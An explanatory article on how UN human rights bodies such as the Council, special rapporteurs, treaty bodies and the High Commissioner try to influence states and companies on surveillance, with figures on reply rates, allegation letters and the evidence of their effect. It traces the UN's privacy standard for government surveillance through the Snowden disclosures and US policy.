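# How UN human rights bodies influence states and companies on surveillance, weapons and AI

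## What are the UN human rights mechanisms, and what can they do?

The United Nations human rights mechanisms are the councils, committees, experts and officials through which the UN examines how governments and, increasingly, companies treat people. Most of them work from Geneva. The best known is the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly. The Council appoints special rapporteurs, who are unpaid independent experts. The treaty bodies are committees of experts that each monitor one human rights treaty, and the High Commissioner for Human Rights is the UN's chief human rights official. Over the past fifteen years or so, all of these mechanisms have taken up surveillance technology, weapons or artificial intelligence, fields in which private firms build much of the equipment and make many of the decisions.

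UN human rights bodies can investigate, ask questions, publish findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order a company to do anything or fine it for refusing. Human rights treaties bind only the states that join them. How much the bodies achieve depends mostly on whether a government, court or investor acts on their work.

### States, experts and officials

People often say "the UN has found" something without saying which part of the UN found it. The distinction matters because the parts differ greatly in independence and authority.

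The Council is a political body. Its members are governments, which consider their allies, trading partners and own human rights records when they vote. It acts mainly through resolutions. At the session that ended in March 2026, it adopted 38 resolutions and extended 19 country and thematic mandates, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026). One resolution, adopted without a vote, called on Iran to cease its attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and other states. Council resolutions are not legally binding on states, even when they use stronger verbs such as "demands" or "condemns". Within the UN, however, the Council uses them to create expert posts, commission reports and open investigations.

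The Council also runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member state in turn takes questions and recommendations from the others and then announces which recommendations it accepts. At its session of June and July 2026, the Council adopted the outcomes for 13 states, including Australia, Georgia and Rwanda, according to the *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* by the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank. The review can stall, as it did in the autumn of 2025, when the Council adopted 15 outcomes but could not adopt Nicaragua's, according to the group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*.

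Special rapporteurs, "independent experts" and a handful of working groups do much the same job under different titles, and together they make up what the UN calls the special procedures. At the end of 2024 the system had 60 mandates, 46 on themes such as privacy or freedom of expression and 14 on single countries, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026), from CGLJ, a centre at Northeastern University's law school, describes how they are appointed. Governments, NGOs and national human rights institutions nominate candidates, a consultative group vets them, and the Council's president appoints them with the members' approval. A rapporteur speaks only for the mandate, so a headline that begins "UN says" may rest on the judgement of one professor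 with a small staff. That judgement may still be right, but no government has agreed to it.

The Council investigates grave situations through bodies with names such as "commission of inquiry" or "fact-finding mission". Their members interview witnesses, collect documents and images, and preserve evidence that a court might use. The Universal Rights Group counted eight dialogues between the Council and such bodies in the autumn 2025 session. An investigation can also take the place of a special rapporteur. The Council has created a special rapporteur post for Syria, but it will stay empty until the commission of inquiry on Syria ends.

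The treaty bodies are separate from the Council. States that have joined a treaty elect the experts who monitor it, and those experts examine each state's record in turn. The most important treaty body for surveillance is the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and which newspapers often confuse with the Human Rights Council. A treaty body can also hear an individual complaint, which a person brings against a state, if the state has accepted the procedure. Nobody can bring such a complaint against a company. The committees registered 306 new complaints in 2025 and had 1,604 pending at the end of the year, according to a weekly update from HRTB (2026), the UN branch that serves them. That backlog equals about five years of new cases. In 166 of the new cases, a committee granted interim measures, which are requests that the state not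 take an irreversible step, such as a deportation, while the case is open.

The High Commissioner is a UN official, not a delegate or an outside expert. The Secretary-General nominates a candidate, and the General Assembly approves the appointment. Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, has held the post since 2022. In July 2026 the Assembly gave him a second term, to October 2030, by 144 votes to 10 with 13 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk* (2026). The United States, Israel and Russia all opposed him. None of his predecessors since the post was created in 1993 has served two full terms, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Human Rights Chief Wins Second Term* (2026). A likely reason is that the job consists largely of criticising the governments that vote on the appointment. His office, OHCHR, publishes its own reports and supplies the staff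 for nearly everyone else described above, so cuts to its budget also affect the rapporteurs and committees.

### The instruments and their legal force

Each of these bodies has its own instruments, and the table lists the nine that matter here. "Legal force" refers only to the document itself, since a state may already have the same obligation under a treaty.

| Instrument | Who issues it | To whom | Legal force | What follows if the recipient ignores it |
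|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The Human Rights Council, by vote or by consensus | States, UN officials, sometimes businesses in general | Does not bind states; does create UN mandates and tasks | The Council can repeat it, appoint an expert or open an investigation |
| Thematic report | A special rapporteur or working group; OHCHR also writes them | The Council or the General Assembly, and through them all states | None; expert advice | Nothing formal |
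| Country visit | A special rapporteur, on the state's invitation | The state visited | None; the visit ends in a report with recommendations | The rapporteur can criticise the state in public; the state can decline further visits |
| Allegation letter | One or more special rapporteurs or working groups | A state, a company or another body | None; a request for information and action | The letter becomes public without a reply |
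| Fact-finding mission | Investigators acting for the Council | The Council, about a state or conflict | Findings bind nobody, though courts and prosecutors can use the evidence | Investigators work from outside the country and publish anyway |
| Concluding observations | A treaty body | The state under review | The treaty binds; the recommendations do not | The committee raises the point again in follow-up and at the next review |
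| General comment | A treaty body | All states that have joined the treaty | Not binding in itself; carries weight as the committee's reading of a binding text | The committee applies the same reading in later reviews and complaints |
| Decision on an individual complaint | A treaty body | The state complained of | Not enforceable like a court judgment; the committees expect compliance in good faith | The committee follows up and can publicise the failure |
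| Universal Periodic Review recommendation | Another state | The state under review | None; the state chooses whether to accept it | Other states can raise it at the next review |

"Not binding" means something different for treaty bodies than for special rapporteurs. When a special rapporteur proposes a new safeguard in a thematic report, a state breaks no law by ignoring it. When the Human Rights Committee finds that a surveillance programme violates the right to privacy, it is interpreting a treaty the state has already accepted. If the committee is right, the state was in breach before the decision and remains in breach if it ignores it. But the committee cannot force the state to comply, and governments sometimes dispute its interpretation.

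Companies are a further step away, because they cannot join the treaties. A committee that dislikes what a company does must ask what the company's government did about it. The commentary in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the main UN standard for firms, describes the practice of international human rights bodies in those terms. They have dealt mostly with violations by states, and in some cases with a state's failure to protect people from businesses. (The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state. It is a different organ with different politics, and not a human rights body.)

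Rapporteurs also need a state's consent before they can visit. By the end of 2024, 128 states had issued standing invitations, which are open offers to receive any of the thematic experts, and rapporteurs made 57 visits to 44 states that year, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Nineteen states had never received a visit, and sixteen of those had requests they had not accepted. Visits also depend on funding, and NGOs told the Council in a joint statement from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2026) that budget cuts had halved the number for 2026.

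Reports face no such barrier, so there are many of them. Special procedures presented 118 reports to the Council and 49 to the General Assembly in 2025, or more than three a week, according to figures annexed to ISHR's *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026). No foreign ministry could act on all of them, and a report that nobody outside Geneva takes up will very likely have no effect.

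### How an allegation letter to a company works

The allegation letter is the only instrument routinely addressed to a company by name. In July 2024, for example, twelve rapporteurs and working groups sent UN Special Procedures' *AL OTH 107/2024* (2024) to Huadian Jinsha River Upstream Hydropower Development, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned group. The letter concerned the Kamtok dam on the upper Yangtze, but the procedure is the same for a software firm.

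Victims, their lawyers or NGOs start the process by sending the experts an account through OHCHR's online form, ideally with the text of any relevant law and a note of earlier letters on the same matter. ISHR (2026) warns people who submit accounts that the experts' teams have limited capacity and that some submissions lead to no action. According to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty's *Submission of information to the special procedures*, the experts send an allegation letter about past abuse, an urgent appeal about abuse that is under way or threatened, and a third type of letter about draft laws and policies.

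A desk at OHCHR coordinates the drafting, and every expert named in a letter must expressly authorise it, according to *Submit a complaint*, a guide from IDSN, a network that campaigns against caste discrimination. The experts usually write jointly, and 596 of the 665 letters and other communications they sent in 2024 went out under more than one mandate.

The letter to Huadian opens with several pages of allegations under the words "According to the information received". The allegations are that the dam would flood two villages and six monasteries, that officials had not properly consulted the Tibetans who would have to move, and that police had beaten and arrested hundreds of people who protested in February 2024. The experts express deep concern, but they write that they "do not wish to prejudge the accuracy of these allegations", and they have not tested them as a court would. A company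 that receives an allegation letter has therefore been asked questions but has not been found guilty.

The experts asked the company for its comments on the allegations, its general policies on human rights due diligence (the process a firm uses to find and prevent harm to people), and what it had done about this dam in particular, including how it had sought the consent of the people affected. They also asked whether it had a complaints procedure, and requested its construction plans, environmental assessments and timetable for moving residents. They urged that "all necessary interim measures" be taken to halt the alleged abuses. Because the company is Chinese, they wrote to the Chinese government at the same time. They list seven earlier letters to Beijing on such concerns, going back to 2018.

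The company had 60 days to answer. After that, the letter and any reply go into a public database searchable by country, mandate and date. Letters about legislation and policy are published after 48 hours, since a bill may pass within two months. The experts also report to the Council on the letters they have sent and the replies they have received, and did so three times in 2024. The UN Human Rights Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025), prepared for the June 2025 session, includes a table of the companies that were sent letters from December 2024 to February 2025, with each company's country, the letter's reference number and any reply. By the end of April, BNP Paribas had sent a substantive reply, while Citigroup, JP Morgan Chase and Saudi Aramco had not replied. No technology companies were among the recipients that quarter.

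The formal procedure ends there. The experts can issue a press release, write again or return to the matter in a thematic report, but they cannot summon witnesses, demand documents or penalise a failure to reply. Any gain comes from publishing the letter, because an NGO, a journalist, a shareholder or an official in the company's home government can then quote it and ask why nobody answered.

### The Guiding Principles and due diligence

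When the experts asked Huadian about due diligence, they were holding it to the Guiding Principles. John Ruggie, a political scientist appointed to the task by the UN Secretary-General, drafted them over several years, and the Council endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles, which come with commentary, cover every business, whatever its size, sector or country. The text states explicitly that they create no new obligations in international law.

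The first part covers the state's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. This duty rests on treaties that states have already joined. It is a duty of conduct, so a government is not automatically responsible for everything a private firm does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The principles then describe the means available to a state, such as enforcing existing laws, attaching conditions to export credit and using its own purchasing contracts.

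International human rights law leaves a large gap for companies that sell abroad. When a firm sells surveillance equipment to a foreign police force, the state that can most easily compel the firm is its "home state", where the firm is based. According to UN commentary, international human rights law does not generally require or forbid that state to regulate what its companies do in other countries. The home state can therefore usually choose whether to regulate such sales.

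The second part deliberately gives companies a "responsibility", rather than a "duty", to respect human rights. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with harm they are involved in, even where local law requires less or the local government takes no interest. National law determines whether anyone can sue or prosecute a company for failing to do so.

How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to harm that someone else causes, it should end its contribution and use any leverage it has over the other party. If it does neither, but its product or service is directly linked to the harm through a customer or supplier, it should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, though it need not provide the remedy itself. If it has no leverage and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship.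 Much of the argument over technology companies is about which of these three kinds of involvement applies, since a firm that sells a general tool will nearly always prefer to be seen as only directly linked to the harm.

The sorting is harder for an AI system because several firms help build it. *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), by BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on these questions, gives the example of a chatbot whose training data contains addresses, bank details and passwords. The chatbot reveals some of these when users ask about particular people. One firm supplied the data, another trained the underlying model without using privacy techniques, and a third built the product with no policy against such queries. On a natural reading of the principles, the model developer contributed to the harm and could not excuse itself by blaming the data supplier.

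Due diligence is the procedure by which a company is supposed to discover this sort of thing before the public does. Principle 17 frames it as a continuing process, concerned with risks to people and not only with risks to the firm, and the next four principles supply the steps:

- **Assess (Principle 18).** Identify the actual and possible harms, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the people who might suffer them. The company should do this before major decisions, such as a product launch or entry to a new market, and repeat it at intervals. For the chatbot, that means asking before release whose details are in the data and what a stalker could extract.
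- **Act (Principle 19).** Give someone the responsibility, the budget and the authority to respond to the findings. An assessment that never reaches the people who decide on training and release does not count for much.
- **Track (Principle 20).** Measure whether the response worked, with numbers where possible and with feedback from those affected, who in this case may never have used the product.
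- **Communicate (Principle 21).** Publish enough for outsiders to judge the response. Where the risk of severe harm exists the company should report formally, though it may protect legitimate commercial secrets.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. This is sensible, but the company itself decides what is severe, how much leverage it has and what is too sensitive to publish. According to the commentary, independent verification "can strengthen" a company's reporting, but Ruggie did not require it. A company's published documents may therefore look much the same whether it carries out due diligence well, badly or for show.

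The third part is access to remedy. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right, and should run or join a complaints procedure that people can find and use. States should provide courts and other public bodies to back up these procedures. According to the commentary, this often fails because claims cost too much, lawyers are hard to find, and a corporate group can arrange its subsidiaries so that the one at fault does not hold the money. Some claimants cannot get justice in the country where the harm took place and cannot get into court in the country where the company is based, whatever the merits of their case.

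## How does a UN finding change conduct, and how often does it?

A UN human rights finding changes conduct when somebody with power of their own, such as a judge, legislator, export official or investor, acts on it. No single figure shows how often this happens. States and companies gave a substantive answer to a little under half of the letters that UN experts sent in 2024, but they may not have changed their conduct as a result. Studies across many countries have found some effects, mostly where people inside the country were already pressing for the same thing.

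### The routes from a text to a change

UN findings change conduct most directly through courts and parliaments. A judge deciding whether a wiretapping law is constitutional can adopt a UN committee's reading of the right to privacy, which then has the force of the judgment. UN experts also submit briefs to courts themselves. In 2024 they did so in the supreme courts of India and the United States, district courts in Jerusalem and The Hague, and three international courts, according to the UN Human Rights Council. National judges follow some UN findings, reject others, and sometimes dispute that a committee has any authority to instruct them. Legislators can use a finding more loosely. When an opposition member quotes a committee's recommendation, the minister has to either accept it or explain on the record why not.

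A report can also put a question before a forum that makes rules. For example, in 2024 the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy proposed that the General Assembly update its 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data files. To go further, the proposal needs a state to sponsor it, diplomats to agree on a text and the Assembly to adopt it. Opponents can try to weaken the text at every step, and the resulting guidelines would still be non-binding. This route probably matters most for new technologies, where there are no agreed rules and the first credible draft often shapes later debate.

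Naming works through money and reputation. When UN investigators name a firm, as they named Facebook over the violence in Myanmar, it may lose customers, investors or staff. How much it loses depends on who those people are. *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* (2018) tested this for countries, using data from 1990 to 2008 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and the distance between them. The more attention NGOs drew to a state's abuses, the more those abuses reduced its exports, but only to countries that respected human rights themselves. If companies are like countries in this respect, being named should do little harm to a firm that sells interception equipment to authoritarian police forces, but more to one that depends on European pension funds or on engineers who could easily work elsewhere.

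Other governments can use a UN finding as evidence. An official deciding whether to license an arms export has to judge what the buyer will do with the weapons, and one proposing sanctions needs a case that will survive a legal challenge. A UN inquiry that has dated the incidents and preserved the evidence helps with both. UN experts sometimes write with this in mind. In 2024 they sent similar letters about arms transfers to a range of states and other parties. But governments also have embassies and intelligence services, so a UN finding may only allow them to say in public what they already knew.

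Treaty reporting is slower and works mostly by giving people in the country an occasion to press their government. A state describes its own record to a committee, local groups submit their own account, and the committee publishes recommendations. A few years later, the committee asks what the state has done about them. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, traced the influence of this process under the Convention against Torture through civil society participation, media attention and legislative activity.

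### How to test a claim of influence

Each of these routes can leave evidence, such as a citation in a judgment or a reason given in a licensing decision, so it is possible to check a claim that the UN changed something. If a country's interior ministry drops a face-recognition system eight months after a special rapporteur criticised it, four questions can help check whether the criticism contributed to the decision.

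1. **Did the finding come before the decision?** The date of the announcement can mislead. The ministry may have decided when it drew up its budget, well before the rapporteur's report.
2. **What reasons did the ministry give?** A reason in a court judgment, an official record or a board minute from the time is better evidence than a press release, and much better than somebody's recollection years later.
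3. **What else was going on?** A lawsuit, a newspaper investigation, an election or a system that simply did not work could each explain the decision. The campaigners who briefed the rapporteur may also have been lobbying the ministry.
4. **What would probably have happened anyway?** It helps to look at similar ministries that no UN expert mentioned. If most of them dropped the same system in the same year, the rapporteur's report probably made little difference.

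The answers sort cases into three grades.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | The face-recognition example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented influence | The state or firm, or an official record, names the UN finding as a reason for the change | The ministry's decision cites the rapporteur's report |
| Plausible contribution | The finding came first and those who brought the change about used it, but other causes were also at work | Campaigners quoted the report in a lawsuit, and the ministry dropped the system to settle it |
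| Timing only | The change followed the finding and nothing else connects them | The ministry dropped the system on grounds of cost, and nobody involved mentioned the report |

Even documented influence does not prove that the UN finding was necessary. A minister who wanted to cancel the system anyway may cite the UN to share the blame. The grade describes the evidence for a connection, so the fourth question needs a separate answer. A grade of "timing only" also does not show that the UN had no effect. Officials may have read the report and said nothing about it, and a company that changed course because of a UN letter would presumably credit its own values to avoid inviting more letters.

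### What becomes of 100 letters

Letters from special rapporteurs are the easiest UN output to count. In 2024 the rapporteurs sent 665 letters to 124 states and 145 other recipients, which drew 349 replies. They classed 308 of the replies as substantive, meaning more than an acknowledgement. The UN Human Rights Council reports a reply rate of 46.62 per cent, although 308 out of 665 is 46.3 per cent.

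Out of 100 letters, about 46 received a substantive reply and six received a lesser one. The other 48 received none, or slightly more than 48, because some letters received more than one reply. A reply counts as substantive whether the government denies everything, describes its constitution at length or releases the prisoner, so the count does not show how many of the 46 letters led to a change.

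The annual total also combines states and companies. A separate count by the UN Human Rights Council allows a comparison between the two. It covers letters sent from December 2024 to February 2025 and replies received up to the end of April.

| Recipients | Letters | Substantive replies | Per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients, 2024 | 665 | 308 | 46 |
| States, December 2024 to February 2025 | 144 | 56 | 39 |
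| Businesses, December 2024 to February 2025 | 23 | 6 | 26 |

The business row leaves out a letter to the International Monetary Fund, which the UN lists among the companies. Both quarterly rates will probably rise, since some recipients had only two months to answer before the count closed. (The state figures are also slightly untidy. The official total is 56 replies, but the country-by-country figures add up to 53.)

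Companies seem to reply less often than states, but 23 letters to companies are too few to be sure, and the letters are not independent of one another. Six went to oil companies in India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under consecutive reference numbers, which suggests that they concerned a single dispute, and none of the six companies had replied. If all six had, the response rate for companies would have been 52 per cent instead of 26.

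The country figures show why a reply is a poor sign of compliance. China answered all four letters it received that quarter, Iran answered both of its letters, and Belarus answered two of three. France and Canada received three letters between them and answered none. These reply rates don't match the five countries' relative respect for human rights. A foreign ministry that wants to look cooperative can quickly draft a reply without anything changing in the country's prisons.

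Replies are still useful because they put the government's version on the record, where a lawyer or journalist can check it against the facts. They also sometimes disclose which law or agency was involved. Silence doesn't show that a company did nothing, because its lawyers may advise it not to answer while its managers quietly fix the problem. A reply rate therefore measures willingness to correspond with the UN rather than changes in conduct.

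That willingness varies a good deal with the subject and the country. Letters sent by the Special Rapporteur on privacy, alone or with others, between June 2006 and April 2025 had a reply rate of 62 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the working group on business and 40 per cent for the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. The rapporteur on Russia had received one reply to 29 letters. The privacy rapporteur's rate may be higher because of which states receive the letters, or because a question about a draft law is less awkward than one about a killing.

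The United States and Israel received more letters from UN experts than any other states in 2025 and gave no substantive reply to any of them, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*. Pakistan, Thailand and India, all current members of the Council, each received at least ten letters that year and gave little or no substantive response. Nine of the 13 states with ten or more visit requests pending or declined over the past five years are also Council members. China has the most, with 21 requests awaiting confirmation, although it replied to every letter that quarter.

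### What happened to the people concerned

A few UN procedures track outcomes, mainly for people whom a state has detained or who have disappeared. The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, which decides whether individual detentions are lawful under international standards, issued 71 opinions in 2024 and learned that year that at least 50 people named in its opinions had been released. Some of the 50 may have been the subject of earlier opinions, and governments release prisoners for many reasons, including the end of a sentence, so these figures don't give a success rate.

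The Committee on Enforced Disappearances, a treaty body, can ask a state to search urgently for a missing person. It had registered 2,210 such requests between 2012 and the start of 2026, according to HRTB. The committee closed 538 of them after the person was found, and in 420 of those cases, about a fifth of all requests, the person was alive. Another 1,361 remained open, and the committee had suspended 311 because the people who made the request had stopped replying. These figures are much better than a reply rate because they record what happened to the missing person. But some of the missing would have been found without the committee's request, and the totals don't show how many.

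It is hard to measure how often states comply with decisions on individual complaints. At the start of 2026 the treaty bodies were following up 1,784 decided cases, more than were still waiting for a decision. This number gives no compliance rate, because it combines recent decisions with old ones and leaves out cases the committees have closed. Any rate also depends on what counts as compliance. A single decision may ask a state to pay compensation, reopen a trial and amend a law. If the state pays but doesn't amend the law, one researcher may record partial compliance and another a failure. In surveillance cases the amendment usually matters most, because the same law puts other people's phones at risk, and it is also the biggest concession for a government.

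Follow-up takes meeting time, which the UN has been cutting. Three treaty bodies shortened their first sessions of 2026 because the UN was short of cash. One of them, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, had 2.6 weeks instead of four. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination lost its entire August 2025 session. If treaty reporting works by repetition, longer gaps between rounds of questions should weaken it.

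### What the studies across countries found

In the most encouraging result for the UN, Creamer and Simmons concluded that reporting to the Committee against Torture and being reviewed by it had helped to reduce torture by adding to domestic pressure. Using data they assembled on the reports states submitted, they compared states' participation in the process with how widespread torture was.

Domestic pressure also mattered in established democracies that take part in the treaty system, where governments might be expected to comply of their own accord. *The (In)effectiveness of UN Human Rights Treaty Body Recommendations* (Krommendijk, 2015) examined the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. Krommendijk's wider research on the three countries drew on official documents and 175 interviews. It supported the idea that recommendations take effect when people at home mobilise around them. He found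 only limited support for two rival explanations, that governments comply to protect their reputation or because they regard the committees as legitimate. This suggests that a well-reasoned recommendation is unlikely to persuade a ministry by itself. Three rich democracies do not represent all states, but they are a favourable setting for UN recommendations, and even there reputation and respect for the committees had little effect.

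Public criticism has a more mixed record. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared governments' human rights practices in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 with the publicity that NGOs, news media and international organisations had given to their abuses. After their abuses were publicised, governments reduced some violations but continued or increased others. One explanation is that a government may be able to lift a newspaper ban by decree but have much less control over how its police treat detainees. Another is that some governments make a visible concession and compensate with abuse elsewhere. The second possibility is a concern for surveillance because a ministry can announce the end of one programme and move the work to an agency that publishes less.

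OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study that measured criticism in finer detail, using a dataset built from Reuters reports. The dataset recorded who did what to whom on a given day, such as Human Rights Watch demanding action by the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The study found that criticism by human rights organisations did not improve a government's conduct on its own, but could have a powerful effect on basic rights such as freedom from torture when the organisations also had a presence in the country, or when other governments and organisations joined in.

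Snyder (2019) is more sceptical, arguing that social science gives "at best tenuous support" to an agenda based on shaming, because the findings are mixed and cause and effect are hard to separate. Criticism may also provoke a backlash, in which people take an attack on their government's conduct as an insult to themselves and rally behind the government. He gives the example of the first Trump administration's policy of separating asylum-seeking parents from their children, which was widely condemned but, in his view, with little result. This is a serious objection, though it applies less to a quiet recommendation on, say, judicial warrants than to a public denunciation. It probably applies less to companies too, since few people feel the loyalty to a software vendor that they feel to their country.

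These studies are only loosely related to surveillance contracts and AI products. The statistical ones mostly measure abuses that governments commit with their own police and soldiers, and those on naming cover naming by NGOs and the press at least as much as by the UN. Their most useful finding for technology, and a recurring one, is that a UN text tends to have more effect when someone in the country, or another government, is pushing for the same change.

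### Why selection biases the evidence

States choose whether to join a treaty and, in practice, whether to report on time. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that a government's existing commitment to human rights, its institutional capacity and the habits of its neighbours all strongly influenced whether it reported under the torture convention. A government already committed to preventing torture is therefore more likely both to report and to reduce torture, whatever the committee does.

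A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 50 of 100 states are inclined to reform, and 80 per cent of them will reduce torture in the next few years, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Of the reformers, 45 submit reports to the committee, while only ten of the others do, and the reports have no effect.

| | States | States that reduce torture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
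| Submitted a report | 55 | 38 | 69% |
| Did not submit a report | 45 | 12 | 27% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would credit the committee with a large effect that does not exist. Statistically controlling for the inclination to reform helps, but researchers can seldom measure all of it. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* makes a related point about joining a treaty. A government may decide whether to ratify and whether to comply as a single choice, based partly on how effective its own courts are. If so, studies should model the two decisions together, but most earlier studies tested them separately.

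Studies of naming have the opposite bias. UN experts and NGOs tend to criticise governments whose abuses are severe or getting worse, so criticism and abuse will go together even if the criticism does some good. But if critics speak up when abuses are at their peak, some improvement is likely afterwards in any case, which can make the criticism look more effective than it was. Publicity also affects how much abuse is recorded, because investigators will record more torture in a country that admits many of them than in one that keeps them out, even if the police behave identically.

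Case studies have their own selection problem, because people are more likely to retell successes. The UN collects "human rights impact stories", and HRTB circulates a link to the 2025 collection in its weekly update. The stories may all be true, but the editors chose them because something changed. To judge how often UN findings work, one also has to count the reports and letters after which nothing changed. These are much harder to find because people have little reason to write about them.

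## What changed in government surveillance?

UN human rights bodies have changed the legal test for surveillance more than they have changed surveillance itself. Between 2009 and 2014 they developed a standard that judges now quote. The United States, whose programmes prompted much of that work, rejects the part that would protect foreigners abroad. Pressure from allies and European courts explains its main reforms since then better than the UN bodies' work does. The clearest official response to a UN finding came from Mauritius, which promised independent security audits of its identity cards after losing a case about fingerprints.

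### What article 17 requires

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Unlike some other articles of the Covenant, it does not list the reasons that can justify a restriction, so the Human Rights Committee and others have had to work out the limits. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) collects their interpretations.

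Surveillance can be "unlawful" under article 17 even if national law authorizes it. In its general comment on the article, the Committee explained that officials may interfere with privacy only on the basis of law, and that the law itself must comply with the Covenant. Even then, the interference must not be "arbitrary", which means it must be reasonable. In *Toonan v. Australia*, a complaint about a Tasmanian law against gay sex, the Committee explained that reasonable interference must be proportionate to its aim and necessary in the particular case.

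Suppose an agency wants to copy all the traffic on an undersea cable to find one bomb-maker. A published law must first set out who can authorise this, whose messages the agency may take, for how long, and what it may do with them afterwards. Secret rules and secret court rulings about what a public law means do not count as law. Catching bomb-makers is a legitimate aim, but the agency must also show that copying the cable has some chance of finding him and that no less intrusive method, such as a warrant for his own phone, would do. On proportionality, OHCHR asked governments to consider "the impact of the measures on the haystack, relative to the harm threatened", so the agency must take into account the effect on everyone whose traffic it copies. The government has the burden of proof throughout.

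OHCHR wrote that bulk surveillance programmes may be arbitrary even if they have a good aim and a clear legal basis, but it did not conclude that they always fail this test. It accepted that a state with proper safeguards might be allowed to carry out quite intrusive surveillance. It was more critical of laws that make phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications in case the police want them later, which it considered neither necessary nor proportionate. The same test applies to newer tools such as commercial spyware and facial recognition.

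### How the standard took shape

In 2009 Martin Scheinin, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued that an independent body should review every secret surveillance system and authorise every interference. In April 2013 Frank La Rue, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that states were no longer limited in the scale or duration of their surveillance. The cost of following people and storing tapes had once helped force governments to choose their targets, but cheap storage had removed that restraint.

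Less than two months after La Rue's report, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The experts' earlier warnings had had little influence on governments, and the General Assembly took up digital surveillance only after the documents showed what the American and British agencies were doing.

In December 2013 the Assembly adopted resolution 68/167, on the right to privacy in the digital age, without a vote. The resolution, which 57 states co-sponsored, affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, called on all states to review their surveillance laws and practices, and asked the High Commissioner for a report. OHCHR sent a questionnaire and received contributions from 29 states, 16 NGOs and a few other bodies before publishing the report in June 2014.

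The report went further than the resolution on several points that governments were disputing. OHCHR was not persuaded by some officials' argument that collecting metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, did not interfere with privacy as long as nobody read the messages. It reasoned that a full set of these records can reveal more about a person's relationships and habits than the messages would. It also concluded that collecting data interferes with privacy even if nobody later looks at it, and that the mere existence of a mass surveillance programme does too.

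Taken literally, that last claim means that a state with a large interception programme interferes with the privacy of everyone who might use the network, including people whose messages it never touches. The interference is a violation only if the state cannot justify it. The claim mainly affects who has to prove what. On OHCHR's reading, a person who suspects surveillance does not have to show that an agency opened her email, which she could almost never do.

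OHCHR also doubted that a judge's approval was sufficient, because in several countries judicial review of surveillance had become a rubber stamp. It favoured a mix of judicial, parliamentary and independent oversight. It criticised governments that reportedly routed data through countries with weaker safeguards so that each agency could obtain from a partner what its own law stopped it from collecting.

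Some contributors to the consultation had suggested a special rapporteur on privacy, and the Human Rights Council created the post in 2015. This changed the UN's own institutions but did not by itself restrain any intelligence agency.

### Does a state owe privacy to people abroad?

Most of the people affected by the programmes Snowden exposed were foreigners outside the United States. Whether the Covenant protects them from American surveillance depends largely on how article 2 is read. It requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the "and" in that phrase as requiring both conditions, so on that reading a Kenyan in Nairobi has no Covenant right against the NSA. The Human Rights Committee reads the phrase as covering people in the state's territory and people elsewhere who are under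 its power or effective control.

The American reading fits the Covenant's wording more naturally, but the Committee's reading better addresses the risk that a state will do abroad what it may not do at home. OHCHR added that a narrow reading would encourage states to outsource surveillance to one another. It also cited the International Court of Justice's finding that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory.

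Even if a state has human rights obligations outside its territory, it may be unclear whether they cover surveillance. The International Court of Justice's best-known opinion on such obligations, in 2004, concerned the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory, where its soldiers controlled the ground. A foreign agency that copies a Kenyan's email does not control that person in any ordinary sense. OHCHR therefore looked at control over the infrastructure instead of the person. In its view, a state has obligations to people if it taps a cable that carries their messages or uses its legal power over a company to get their data.

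The argument from legal power over companies seems stronger than the argument from cable-tapping. If the US government orders a Californian email provider to hand over the Kenyan's messages, it is using American law against an American company on American soil. It is odd to say that the United States has enough jurisdiction to take the messages but not enough to have any duties to the person who wrote them. The argument from cable-tapping is harder to make because the state may have no lawful authority where the cable runs.

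In its concluding observations of March 2014, the Committee called on the United States to ensure that its surveillance respects legality, necessity and proportionality "regardless of the nationality or location" of the people under direct surveillance. It raised surveillance with the United States again in 2023. The US government has kept to its narrower reading of the treaty, but it has given foreigners some protection as a matter of its own policy. The dates help show how much of that protection can be credited to the UN.

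| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 68/167 |
| January 2014 | President Obama issues PPD-28, a directive that extends some privacy safeguards to foreigners |
| March 2014 | The Human Rights Committee adopts its observations on the United States |
| June 2014 | OHCHR completes its report |
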